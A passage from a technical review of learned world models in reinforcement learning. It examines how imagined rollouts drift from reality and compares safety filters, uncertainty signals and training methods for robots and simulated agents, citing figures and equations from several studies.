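where $\hat m_t$ is the imagined height and vertical speed of the body, and $\mathrm{kin}$ continues the motion at constant speed for 25 milliseconds. A low value is not a good sign in itself, since a model that always continues at constant speed scores zero. The test is whether the error changes with friction as it does in the simulator.

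One experiment tested a DreamerV3 agent, which had learned to walk from body measurements instead of images, at 13 friction levels between 0.1 and 1.7 times the normal value. At each level, the model received five observations and imagined the rest of a 64-step rollout, with the trained policy choosing the actions. In the simulator, the error rose as friction fell, with a slope of −0.220 on logarithmic scales (95% confidence interval −0.301 to −0.142). In imagination, the slope was −0.009 (−0.096 to 0.082), and two more training runs gave equally flat slopes.

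The model may have had no way of responding. Friction $\mu$ is not among its inputs and becomes apparent only when the feet slip. Five observations cover 125 milliseconds, less than one gait cycle. An exact model would predict

$$p(\text{future} \mid o_{1:5}) = \sum_\mu p(\text{future} \mid o_{1:5}, \mu)\; p(\mu \mid o_{1:5}).$$

If the five observations $o_{1:5}$ are the same at every friction level, this prediction will be too. The original models were also trained only at normal friction. In the simulator, the kinematic-consistency error did not detectably depend on friction over 8, 16 or 32 steps. Other body measurements might reveal a slip sooner, so the five observations could still have contained some sign of it.

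Schäfer and colleagues also trained an agent on the whole range of friction levels. Its imagined trajectories stayed flat, with a slope of −0.026, but the slope in the simulator halved to −0.114. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.211 to 0.049, so this control doesn't clearly distinguish the model's slope from the simulator's. They acknowledge that the observed sequence is short and suggest extending it to as many as 64 steps.

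In the experiment, the imagined rollouts didn't respond to friction, but the model might have responded if it had been given more evidence. This mismatch is still imagination drift, because real futures from the same physical situation depend on friction. A robot on a wet floor has the same problem if it plans its braking before its wheels have ever slipped.

### Rare penalties in 512 drives

Li, Cao and colleagues (*Dreamer-SAC*, 2026) ran the replay test on a driving agent that uses an RSSM. The agent receives a camera image, distance measurements and its own speed and steering. It loses 40 points for crashing or leaving the road. The researchers drew 512 trajectories from the replay buffer and replayed the recorded actions for five steps. The average absolute reward error grew from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth.

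This growth doesn't show whether the model missed real crashes or predicted ones that didn't happen. If it predicted every ordinary reward correctly, an error of 3.698 would mean that it wrongly omitted or added a 40-point penalty in about 9% of cases.

The predicted rewards include more extreme penalties than the real ones. Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the model overestimates crashes and departures from the road, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning rare events. Models trained on mostly safe data would be expected to underestimate danger instead, although the replay buffer of an agent still learning to drive may contain many crashes.

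A model can predict too many penalties overall and still miss real crashes. Suppose 20 of the 512 drives end in a crash and the model predicts crashes in 40 others. It then predicts twice as many penalties as occur but misses all 20 crashes. Only comparing each drive with its own prediction can reveal this. The model had also trained on data from the same buffer as these drives, so its errors on new drives could be larger.

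The similarity between real and imagined latent states fell only from 0.438 to 0.371, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Most of the mismatch was already present after a single prediction. Some of it could be sampling noise if the comparison included the random code, and comparing two random draws from the same posterior would show how much.

Other results in the paper suggest optimism. Agents trained on 20-step rollouts had the highest value estimates but earned a real return of only 285.6, compared with 371.4 for 5-step rollouts. These results and the replay result can both be true of the same model, because the replay follows recorded actions, whereas training favours actions whose penalties the model leaves out.

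### Is the right ranking enough?

*DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner doesn't need accurate predictions as long as it ranks the available actions correctly. A robot policy proposes several short action sequences, and the system adds simple standard movements. A latent world model imagines the outcome of each, and a value model scores the imagined images. The robot then executes the sequence with the highest score.

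On recorded clips, the scores for real and imagined images had a correlation of 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, the imagined scores rank two random clips in the same order as the real scores about 73% of the time. With unfamiliar objects, using imagined scores to choose among candidates raised the robot's success rate from 23.75% to 66.25%, whereas choosing at random among the same candidates never succeeded.

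The correlation is limited evidence for the ranking. A real clip exists only for the action the robot took, so the test compares different moments rather than alternative actions at the same moment. Some scenes score higher than others, which can produce a correlation even if the model can't distinguish between the alternatives within a scene. Cui and colleagues also observed wrong rankings when different outcomes looked similar from the single camera view.

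A safety filter needs more than a correct ranking of plans because it has to decide whether an action is safe enough. Suppose three plans have real collision risks of 2%, 10% and 30%, and the model predicts 0.2%, 1% and 3%. The ranking is correct, but a filter with a 5% limit accepts all three. If the 2% plan isn't available, a planner that only ranks will choose the 10% plan when it should stop. A limit on cumulative safety penalties also depends on the predicted amounts.

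Shan and colleagues encountered this problem with general-purpose AI models that judged planned robot motions from the current images. One of them, Kimi K3, rated a hazardous motion riskier than a safe one in 81% of pairs but flagged only 48% of the hazards at a threshold of 0.5. *SafeDojo* reports the same kind of ranking score, between 91% and 97%, for its safety head on imagined inputs, but doesn't report what share of hazards the head misses at a given threshold.

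A designer can lower the threshold using held-out recordings, as Kim and colleagues did for the spilled rice. This works as long as the relation between predicted and real risk stays the same, but drift can make it vary with rollout depth and between situations. If a rollout in which the pillar has disappeared gets the same score as one in an empty corridor, no threshold can separate them.

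## Detecting drift while the agent is running

A replay test needs a recording of what happened next, but a running agent has to choose an action before its outcome is known. A warning signal computed before the action can therefore be based only on the current latent state, the proposed action and the model's own predictions. One time step later, the signal can also use the next camera image, which may show that the prediction was wrong, but by then the agent has already acted.

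### Disagreement about the next step

Seo and colleagues, who described the car that jumps to safety in imagination, built a filter called UNISafe that acts on ensemble disagreement. They first train an RSSM and freeze it. They then train a handful of extra networks (five for robot arms, ten for the car) on the same recordings to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Network $k$ outputs a Gaussian distribution $f_k$, whose variance represents real randomness. The disagreement among $K$ networks is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

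$$u = H_2\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H_2(f_k), \qquad H_2(p) = -\ln \int p(z)^2\, dz.$$

The entropy $H_2$ is large for a spread-out distribution. The first term measures the spread of all the predictions pooled together. Subtracting the second term, the average spread of the individual predictions, leaves mainly the disagreement among them.

Suppose two networks predict positions for an obstacle that are half a metre apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the score is 0.69, close to the maximum for two equally precise networks. If each has a standard deviation of 1 m, the two distributions nearly coincide and the score is only 0.03. The variance of the two predicted positions, a simpler and common score, is the same in both cases.

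UNISafe scores the state and action together because the imagined car lands in a familiar place through a transition on which the networks had no data. Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 recorded drives that never entered the failure region. A value function built with a density estimate of the latent state alone flagged 56% of the unsafe states as unsafe. Including the action in the density estimate raised this to 87%, and the ensemble score reached 95% while classifying 93% of the safe states as safe.

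### Setting the threshold

The filter treats a prediction as unreliable when its score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues have no labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions, so they calibrate $\epsilon$ on held-out recordings of familiar ones. For each recording, they find a score that only a small share of its steps exceed, then choose $\epsilon$ so that nearly all of these scores are at or below it. With 99 recordings and tolerances of 10% of steps and 5% of recordings, $\epsilon$ is the 95th smallest of the 99 scores. For a new recording from the same source, the probability that at most 10% of its steps score above $\epsilon$ is then at least 95%.

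This conformal guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but not the number of bad predictions that go undetected. The threshold that Kim and colleagues calibrated on real rice spills does limit those misses. The choice of threshold strongly affects detection. When Seo and colleagues raised the calibrated threshold by 0.3 in the car test, the share of unsafe states recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

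Transitions above the threshold join the failure set. The filter replaces the failure classifier's margin $\ell(z)$ with

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

If the classifier gives an imagined state a margin of 0.8, but the transition into it scores 1.4 against a threshold of 1, the new margin is −0.4 for $\kappa = 1$. The transition now counts as a failure, and the filter's Bellman equation carries the negative value back to the states that lead to it. The safety policy also learns to avoid the transition, which steers the filter toward actions that the model can predict.

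### Fewer failures, more interruptions

In a simulated block-plucking task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. A DreamerV3 policy attempted this from 1,000 random starting positions with each filter:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Incomplete | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
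| Plain latent filter | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Uncertainty filter trained on successes only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 13.5% |
| UNISafe with variance of best guesses | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 50.9% |
| UNISafe with divergence score | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain latent filter, but it replaced five times as many actions. Most of the failures it prevented became unfinished attempts, not successes. The variance score led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but the difference is small for 1,000 trials, and more than a quarter of its attempts ran out of time. So the divergence score's main advantage over the variance score in this task is that it interrupts less.

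Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, after training the model on 720 trajectories, 90 of which were failures. When they replayed the actions from 50 recordings of the tower collapsing, fewer towers fell with UNISafe than with the plain filter. When a person controlled the arm, UNISafe allowed careful tilting and pulling but stepped in when the person made erratic movements.

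### When all the networks agree and are wrong

Low disagreement between networks shows only that they learned the same thing. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for a familiar transition can still be wrong, and that networks trained separately from the world model may not reflect its uncertainty. The attractor behaviour that Berger and colleagues observed also hides errors that build up over a long rollout.

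Cao and Bansal showed that the score can fail on a single step too. When their simulated car entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, the UNISafe score hardly changed and stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. Across positions and headings, the score was no higher inside the zone than outside. The networks had all learned from drives at the old speed, so nothing in their training made their predictions differ inside the zone.

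A second existing filter, ACoFi, missed the change for a different reason. It adjusts its safety threshold by comparing the value function with its training target. Both came from rollouts of the same wrong model, so they could be consistent with each other but wrong about the car. ACoFi's error signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up.

### Checking each prediction against the next image

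Cao and Bansal's own filter uses the camera to find out how wrong the model is. At each time step it does the following:

1. The encoder infers the latent state $z_t$ from the new image, and the filter measures its distance from the state predicted one step earlier, $e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t \rVert$.
2. From the errors so far, the filter computes a radius $q_{t+1}$ that should cover most errors.
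3. The model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ under the proposed action. All latent states within the radius of $\hat z_{t+1}$ form an uncertainty set.
4. The filter searches this set for the state with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below the safety threshold, the safety policy takes over.

Suppose the safety threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a value of 0.4. If the search radius is small, the lowest value nearby might be 0.3, so the filter allows the action. A run of large errors increases the radius, and the search may then include a state with a value of 0.05. In that case the filter intervenes, even though the predicted state hasn't changed.

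The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which corrects itself as errors arrive. The radius is roughly the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of past errors, and after each step

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda_c(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. Cao and Bansal use a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and a step size $\lambda_c$ of 0.05. An error outside the radius lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which moves the radius to a higher quantile, and an error inside raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. The two balance when one error in five falls outside.

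On its own, this update achieves its target in the long run for any sequence of errors, even if the floor becomes slippery halfway through. But the radius could grow so large that the set contains latent states with no physical meaning. Cao and Bansal therefore cap the radius at a value calibrated on held-out recordings. They start each episode at the cap because there are no errors to learn from yet.

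With the cap, the coverage theorem gives a modest guarantee. Under the settings of the simulated arm experiment, there is a 95% probability that the error exceeds the radius in at most 47% of the steps of a 100-step episode, or 32% for 1,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that the episode resembles the calibration recordings, which a change in the physics or the filter's own interventions can violate. Even perfect coverage wouldn't bound the number of collisions, because the theorem covers only errors in latent space, and the value function, which learned from the same faulty model, may be wrong throughout the set.

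### Results on a simulated and a real arm

In the slippery zone, the measured error rose sharply, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then tested a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When the model made only its ordinary errors, their filter had the fewest failures of all the methods and a comparable success rate.

They also created a mismatch by changing the time step that the model assumed or by feeding it delayed images. Their filter then had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, largely because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar and called the safety policy until the arm stalled, leaving the task unfinished but the vase standing. Cao and Bansal suspect that contact between objects and the larger range of movements make the networks disagree more often than in the car task.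 Their filter also left more attempts unfinished under these conditions, partly because the task policy had not learned to resume after an interruption.

In the hardware test, a robot arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings in each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in total. In ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the plain filter and ACoFi prevented hardly any, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented most. With images ten steps old (two thirds of a second), the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. UNISafe's score stayed low in that condition because the old images were still familiar.

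These replays favour UNISafe in one respect, because fixing the task policy's actions in advance prevents the cycle of interruptions that stalled the arm in simulation.

An error-based alarm can go off only after an error has occurred. In the slippery zone, the car had a few steps between the first surprise and the obstacle. A wheeled robot on a wet floor may get no such warning if its wheels grip normally until it brakes for a pillar that is already close. The signal also can't distinguish a wrong model from a random event. In the tomato test, it spiked when the tomato bounced around in the dustpan, which even an exact model could not have predicted from the images.

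### Doubt based on experience

Wen and colleagues proposed a signal that is available before the action, as ensemble disagreement is, but needs no extra networks. Their Lucid world model changes how a Dreamer-style prior produces its probabilities. For each categorical variable in the code, the network normally outputs one number per possible value, and only the relative sizes matter. The Lucid world model converts these numbers into non-negative amounts of evidence $e_i$ and also uses their total $S$:

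$$u = \frac{W}{W+S}, \qquad p_i = (1-u)\,\frac{e_i}{S} + \frac{u}{K_c}.$$

Here $u$ is the doubt, $W$ is a constant (2 for DreamerV3) and $K_c$ is the number of possible values. Evidence of 6, 2 and 0 for three values gives a doubt of 0.2, while evidence of 60, 20 and 0, in the same proportions, gives 0.02. A standard DreamerV3 prior always mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution, which corresponds to a doubt of 0.01 for every transition, including those absent from its training data.

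Training has to make the total evidence reflect how much experience the agent has had with each combination of state and action. An additional loss term pulls all evidence towards zero. The usual loss counteracts this pull on transitions from the replay buffer, because the model can't make a sharp prediction while its doubt is high. Nothing counteracts it for combinations the agent never tried, so the doubt there should rise. In an idealised table with a separate entry for each combination, eight experiences give a doubt of 0.2, and none gives a doubt of 1. A neural network shares its weights across all combinations, so experiments are needed to check whether the doubt behaves this way in practice.

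The doubt can also stay high when the model has plenty of experience. According to Wen and colleagues' analysis, it can't settle below $K_c$ times the probability of the least likely value. For a variable with two equally likely values, the doubt would stay at 1 however often the model had seen the outcome. This matters less with the 32 values that DreamerV3 uses, since most of them usually have a probability near zero.

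To judge a whole rollout, Wen and colleagues convert the average doubt $\bar u_k$ at each step into trust and multiply:

$$C_n = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1-\bar u_k}{1-0.01}.$$

If the doubt is 0.4 at steps three and four and 0.01 elsewhere, trust falls to 0.61 and then 0.37, and stays there. Ensemble disagreement has the weakness that it drops again when a rollout returns to familiar states, whereas trust stays low, provided the doubt rose when the rollout first went wrong. The agent's training uses the same product, so that returns depend less on imagined steps with low trust and more on the critic.

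### Falls, dead ends and deaths

When Wen and colleagues replaced the actions in DreamerV3 rollouts with random ones, the doubt rose by 30% to 133%, depending on the task, while disagreement in a latent ensemble changed by less than 10%. In a run with a simulated cheetah, the doubt crossed its alarm threshold before each of 20 consecutive falls, with a median lead of four steps. The entropy of the same predictions gave no warning of any fall. With only 20 falls, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level, and the result doesn't measure how often the alarm goes off without a fall following.

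Low trust should also mark the imagined steps with the largest errors. Discarding the least trusted fifth of steps reduced the average error, but so did discarding the deepest fifth, which requires no measure of doubt. When Wen and colleagues compared only steps at the same depth, discarding by trust removed 11.0% of the error over ten training runs, compared with 6.8% for the doubt of a single step and 3.6% for entropy. Trust therefore adds some information beyond depth, but a limited amount. In the rollout where lava never appeared, trust had fallen to 0.16 by the sixth step, compared with a median of 0.42 for rollouts from calm scenes.

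For the navigation test, Wen and colleagues used a ViZDoom maze and, after training, repainted the far half of a dead end without moving any walls. A rule made the agent turn around when its uncertainty stayed above the alarm threshold for three frames. The agent turned at step 24 and reached the goal at step 190. With the same weights and random seed but without the rule, it circled in the dead end until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. This is a single pair of runs. The new paint was harmless, and the alarm helped because turning around happened to be the right move in a dead end.

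A larger test in Crafter measured how often the agent died. At each step, the agent imagined eight futures and chose the one with the best score. Over 50 seeds, weighting the scores by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, about 7%, even though it changed the agent's choice 43% of the time.

The maze also shows that a model can predict correctly in an unfamiliar place. Wen and colleagues opened a room that had been sealed during training. The Lucid world model's doubt was higher for a frame from this room than for a familiar frame 77% of the time. In an ordinary DreamerV3 model, the one-step image error was higher for the new room only 10% of the time, because its walls looked like all the others and the next image was easy to predict. Cao and Bansal's filter measures error in latent space instead of images, but that error would also be low in a new room where the predictions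 are correct. In the slippery zone, by contrast, the scene was familiar but the predictions were wrong. Doubt would probably fail there along with the ensemble, since the car had often taken the same actions in similar scenes. The next image would not necessarily correct the doubt, because the Lucid world model adds the image's evidence to that of the prediction. This addition can never raise the doubt about the resulting state, even if the two conflict.

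### Searching for the worst plausible future

The alarms described so far test whether the model's predictions are reliable. Even with a reliable model, an agent can still be misled if it samples only a few of the possible futures the model predicts. For example, if a bag spills in one of 20 imagined futures, a single sample will usually show no spill.

*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches video world models for futures in which a described event happens, such as coffee beans spilling. These models start from random noise and turn it into a video step by step. For a given action sequence, the noise alone determines which future appears. StressDream adjusts the noise over 10 to 20 rounds, guided by a vision-language model's assessment of whether the video shows the event. A second objective keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because the search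 would otherwise produce implausible videos of the event.

On 100 recorded failures from six robot tasks, the steered model imagined the failure in 94% of cases, compared with 54% for unsteered sampling. It didn't imagine spills from a closed bag or from an open bag of sticky candy. Seo, Veer and colleagues then fine-tuned a robot policy on successful demonstrations, giving a tenth of the usual weight to those that failed under steering. The policy succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 39% when all demonstrations had equal weight.

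StressDream's search can find only what the model has learned. A driving model that had never trained on collisions could not generate one, however strongly StressDream steered it. Each imagined video also takes several minutes to generate, so the method can test a policy in advance but is too slow to provide warnings while a robot is moving.

A latent version is fast enough for a safety filter. Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, replace the RSSM's prediction with the most harmful alternative that is close to it in KL divergence. An out-of-distribution detector rules out alternatives unlike the training data, because a nearby latent state can still be physically impossible. The filter and an adversary that picks the alternatives train against each other. In tests with a real robot arm, this reduced the failure rate from 44%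 to 13%. (The method is called LUCID but has nothing to do with the Lucid world model.)

Seo and Bajcsy calibrate the range of their search in advance around the model's own uncertainty, so the search can guard against a bad outcome before anything has gone wrong. The range in Cao and Bansal's search depends on observed errors, so it can respond when the world no longer behaves as the model learned.

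### How many safe actions a filter refuses

Any of these filters could avoid failures by rejecting everything, and UNISafe nearly did so when its arm stalled. In November 2026, Mootz and colleagues proposed a way to measure how much of this caution is unavoidable given the latent state.

Mootz and colleagues group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains 90 safe transitions and one hazardous one, a filter that makes a single decision per cell can avoid the hazard only by refusing the 90 safe transitions too. The overlap is the share of all safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. They prove that a filter of this kind has to refuse at least this share of the safe transitions if it accepts none of the recorded hazards.

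In the maze with the movable block, the overlap was 96% to 97% for the planner's latent state and 44% to 46% for the separate safety encoder. These figures depend on cell size, and they fell to about 85% and 37% with twice as many latent groups. A trained classifier can also distinguish transitions within a cell, which is why the calibrated filters refused only 30% and 16% of safe actions.

Those refusals decided whether the planner could do its job:

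| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| On the planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| On the latent state trained with safety labels | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| On the separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns of results cover the 109 episodes in which the ball could reach the goal, and the contact counts cover all 150. With the filter on the planner's latent state, the ball rarely touched the block even though the filter couldn't detect it, mainly because the filter stopped the ball so often. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that a filter recognises a hazard, unless it also refuses few safe actions.

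The trade-off also depends on the calibration level. When the filter uses the planner's latent state, lowering the share of hazards it may accept from 20% to 0.2% raises the share of safe actions it refuses from 4% to 67%. With a latent state this poor, a strict limit on missed hazards prevents the robot from taking most safe actions.

### Which drift each signal can reveal

The signals differ most on predictions that look familiar but are wrong:

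| Kind of drift | Ensemble disagreement | Evidence-based doubt | Error against the next image | Search for bad futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined state unlike the training data | Often, but networks can agree | Yes, in the tests so far | Only once the real outcome differs | No, the search avoids such states |
| Wrong successor after an unfamiliar action | Usually, before the action | Usually, and trust stays low afterwards | Only after the action | Not reliably |
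| Wrong successor because the physics changed | No, if the scene looks familiar | Probably not | Yes, after the first error | Only if the model considers the real outcome possible |
| Harm predicted too rarely | Only where data are scarce | Only where data are scarce | Not from a single outcome | Yes, if the model gives the harm some chance |
| Hazard missing from the latent state | No | No | Not until it changes something the state records | No |

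Ensemble disagreement and uncertainty can give early warning of drift caused by gaps in the data. Only comparing predictions with real images can detect a change in familiar physics, and it does so after a delay. Searching for bad futures corrects for drawing too few samples, but it still misses outcomes that the model cannot predict.

The last row has the same explanation in every column. As in the maze with the movable block, nothing computed from the latent state and action can reveal a hazard that the latent state omits. The error against the next image also stays small as the ball approaches the block. The error may jump when the ball hits the block and stops, because the model predicted that the ball would keep rolling. Combining signals doesn't help, since they all depend on the same latent state.

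## Reducing drift during training

A warning signal does not make the world model more accurate. Methods for reducing drift differ in what they assume causes it. The simplest explanation is that the training data covers too little of the environment.

### Filling gaps in the data

In June 2026, Hansen and Wang argued that hallucination is mainly a problem of data coverage, and that better training data can prevent it without a new architecture. To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 trajectories from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. It contains 427 hours of video with the action and reward recorded for every frame, and each task comes with a working simulator. Part of the data came from expert policies. The rest came from random actions, deliberately disturbed experts and people playing with a keyboard, because a model trained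 only on expert data never learns what happens after a mistake.

Hansen and Wang trained a Dreamer 4-style model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten. They then derived three predictors of error that need no labels and no extra training. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how far the result has moved:

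$$u_r = \lVert \hat z - \mathrm{Enc}(\mathrm{Dec}(\hat z)) \rVert.$$

The second measures how much a prediction still changes during the later denoising passes. The third is the spread among predictions that start from different random noise. Fast-moving scenes raise all three, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion in the latent state.

On 9,000 held-out sequences, each predictor's rank correlation with rollout error was about 0.80 in absolute value. This error is relative to a forecast that repeats the last frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. The predictors are divided by motion, which raises them in the same scenes, so part of the correlation may come from motion alone. The baseline results support this. For finding rollouts that did no better than the repeated frame, motion alone had an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random bad case above a random good one)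 of 0.927, while the predictors scored between 0.919 and 0.939. The predictors added more for finding rollouts that ignored the action, scoring 0.87 to 0.89 against 0.80 for motion alone.

Like other detectors of unusual states, the first predictor doesn't notice when a pillar vanishes from a familiar corridor, because the model can still decode the empty corridor into an image and re-encode it with little error.

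The easiest remedy changes only how often each recording appears in training. With 260 episodes per task, a 1,000-step game contributes 260,000 frames, while a 25-step manipulation task contributes only 6,500. Sampling frames uniformly therefore shows the model the game 40 times as often. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling every task equally. Rollout quality rose by 0.88 decibels, or about 18% less squared pixel error, and the predictions became more sensitive to actions.

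Longer training could explain some of this. When only the encoder and decoder were trained on balanced data and the dynamics model continued training on the old mix, rollouts still improved by 0.42 decibels. But sensitivity to actions hardly changed, so the balanced data do seem to matter for the dynamics model.

Accidents within a task remain rare even when the tasks are balanced. Showing the model each crash more often distorts the probabilities it learns. If a manoeuvre ends in a crash once in 200 attempts, and each crash appears 20 times as often as each safe attempt, the model learns a crash rate of 20/219, or about 9%, instead of 0.5%. Sampling all attempts at the manoeuvre more often, whatever their outcome, avoids this distortion.

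### Collecting what is missing

Resampling can't help with a task that the data don't contain. For the ten held-out tasks, Hansen and Wang used $u_r$ to decide what to record. A planner imagines candidate action sequences 32 steps ahead and executes the one with the highest $u_r$, where the model is probably most wrong. After 16 steps it plans again. Hansen and Wang collected 50 trajectories per task in this way, fine-tuned the model on them, and repeated the exercise with other sources of data:

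| Data for fine-tuning | Rollout quality against repeated frame | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 dB | 0.276 |
| No movement | +0.66 dB | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 dB | 0.228 |
| Guided by $u_r$ | +3.00 dB | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 dB | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 dB | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 dB | 0.390 |

The task score measures how well a planner does with the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118. Fine-tuning on the guided data, which required no expert, closed a little over half of the gap between the score without fine-tuning and the score with expert data. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little.

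Fine-tuning on idle or random trajectories greatly improved the predictions but made control worse. One reason is that these trajectories rarely reach the situations a successful agent passes through. The planner may be another reason, because it starts its search from the actions of a policy that imitates the data. If fine-tuning also updated that policy, idle trajectories would have trained it to do nothing.

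Most of the error on the new tasks came from the encoder and decoder rather than the dynamics model. Fine-tuning the dynamics alone on random data left rollout quality at −11.29 decibels, and quality improved greatly only when the encoder and decoder were also fine-tuned on the new scenes. An existing encoder-decoder pair, trained on far more video from elsewhere, reconstructed these scenes well without fine-tuning. The images used to train the encoder and decoder therefore need not come from the robot's own environment, although data on the consequences of actions probably must.

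On ten tasks the model already knew, the combined data led to a task score of 0.308, below the 0.384 from human play alone, so more data did not guarantee better control there either.

The variety of training data can matter separately from its volume. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, compared two checkpoints of the same robot policy that had similar average success, although one could occasionally solve a wider range of starting situations. They collected the same number of rollouts from each, added the successful ones to the original data, and trained new policies. Rollouts from the wider-ranging checkpoint led to higher success rates, at 37.1% against 32.1% on a threading task and 55.8% against 50.2% on putting away a mug. The experiment tested policies rather than world models, so it supports the coverage argument only by analogy.

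Hansen and Wang measured prediction error and task scores, not constraint violations. They also collected their data in simulators, where crashes do no damage. On a real robot, the same rule would steer towards situations the model predicts least accurately, which could include collisions. The closest evidence about harm comes from FOSP, whose agent violated the constraint more often after training on mostly safe data, though its world model may not have been the cause.

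### Anchoring the dynamics

In April 2026, Hiremath proposed a second diagnosis, that nothing outside the latent space constrains the dynamics. A rollout can be consistent with what the prior has learned and still show a leg passing through the floor. GIRL therefore ties the prior to DINOv2, a frozen vision network.

DINOv2 turns each real image into 768 numbers, which a learned projection reduces to a feature vector $c_t$ of 128. The mean of the prior is then

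$$\mu(h_t, c_t) = \mu_0(h_t) + W_g\,\sigma(W_c c_t + b_c),$$

where $\mu_0$ is the ordinary prediction from memory and the second term is a learned correction. An extra loss trains a small network to recover $c_t$ from the latent code, which pushes the code to keep what DINOv2 recognises in the image.

Imagined rollouts have to estimate $c_t$ from the memory $h_t$, so the anchor depends on the same memory that may have drifted. As written in the paper, the extra loss applies to codes inferred from real images, so it can improve imagined codes only indirectly.

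GIRL's other change concerns the KL penalty. DreamerV3 gives this penalty a fixed weight, while GIRL sets a limit $\delta$ on the average divergence $\Delta$ from posterior to prior and adjusts the weight $\beta$ to enforce it:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta + \eta_\beta\,(\mathbb{E}[\Delta] - \delta), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta_\delta\,(0.5\,I - 1.5\,P).$$

Both values have fixed upper and lower bounds. The weight behaves like the Lagrange multiplier in a constrained agent, with drift in place of cost. $I$ is the disagreement among five copies of the prior, and $P$ measures how badly their pooled prediction matched the next real observation. If $I$ is 0.9 and $P$ is 0.1, the bracketed term is +0.3 and the limit loosens, allowing the model to learn something new. If $I$ is 0.2 and $P$ is 0.4, the term is −0.5 and the limit tightens. However, $\Delta$ compares the prior and posterior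 one real step at a time, so the limit doesn't directly constrain a chain of imagined steps.

Hiremath reports that GIRL drifts 38% to 61% less than DreamerV3 on standard control tasks, but the drift metric supplies GIRL's prior with features of the later images. The task scores don't have this defect. Across eight control tasks, three with random pictures as backgrounds, GIRL's normalised score was 0.81 and DreamerV3's was 0.67. GIRL scored 0.72 without the image features and 0.70 with a fixed KL weight, so the image features and the variable KL weight both seem to contribute.

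A version of GIRL with an encoder as large as DINOv2, but trained only on the tasks, scored 0.69 across the study's 18 tasks, compared with 0.78 for full GIRL. This suggests that DINOv2's pretraining matters more than its size. Hiremath attributes the benefit to features that respond to the agent's posture and hardly change with the background. This could be a drawback for a safe agent, because a pillar by the wall may count as background.

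The theory behind GIRL is weaker than its text suggests. Hiremath writes that the bound on lost value avoids the factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, which makes older bounds useless when the discount factor $\gamma$ is close to 1. Theorem 3.3 nevertheless reads

$$V^{*} - V^{\hat\pi} \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[d].$$

The left side is the value lost by using the policy that is best in the model. $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\varepsilon$ bounds the one-step model error everywhere, and $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is the average error over the states the policy visits. The first term has a squared denominator, and the proof in the appendix gives the second term one too.

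With GIRL's discount factor of 0.995, the first term of the bound is about $79{,}600\,R_{\max}\,\varepsilon$. Two policies can differ in value by at most $400\,R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$, which can be as large as 2, is below about 0.005. The theorem therefore gives no practical assurance about the agent, though this doesn't affect the measured scores. Hiremath reports scores, success rates and drift, but not the number of constraint violations.

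### Repairing single predictions

If only a few parts of a predicted scene are wrong, correcting those parts may be enough. Alrasheed and colleagues do this in MEND without changing the world model. The world model represents each scene as 196 latent vectors, one per image patch. The most suspicious fifth of the patches contained about a third of the error in single-step predictions and over 80% deep in a rollout.

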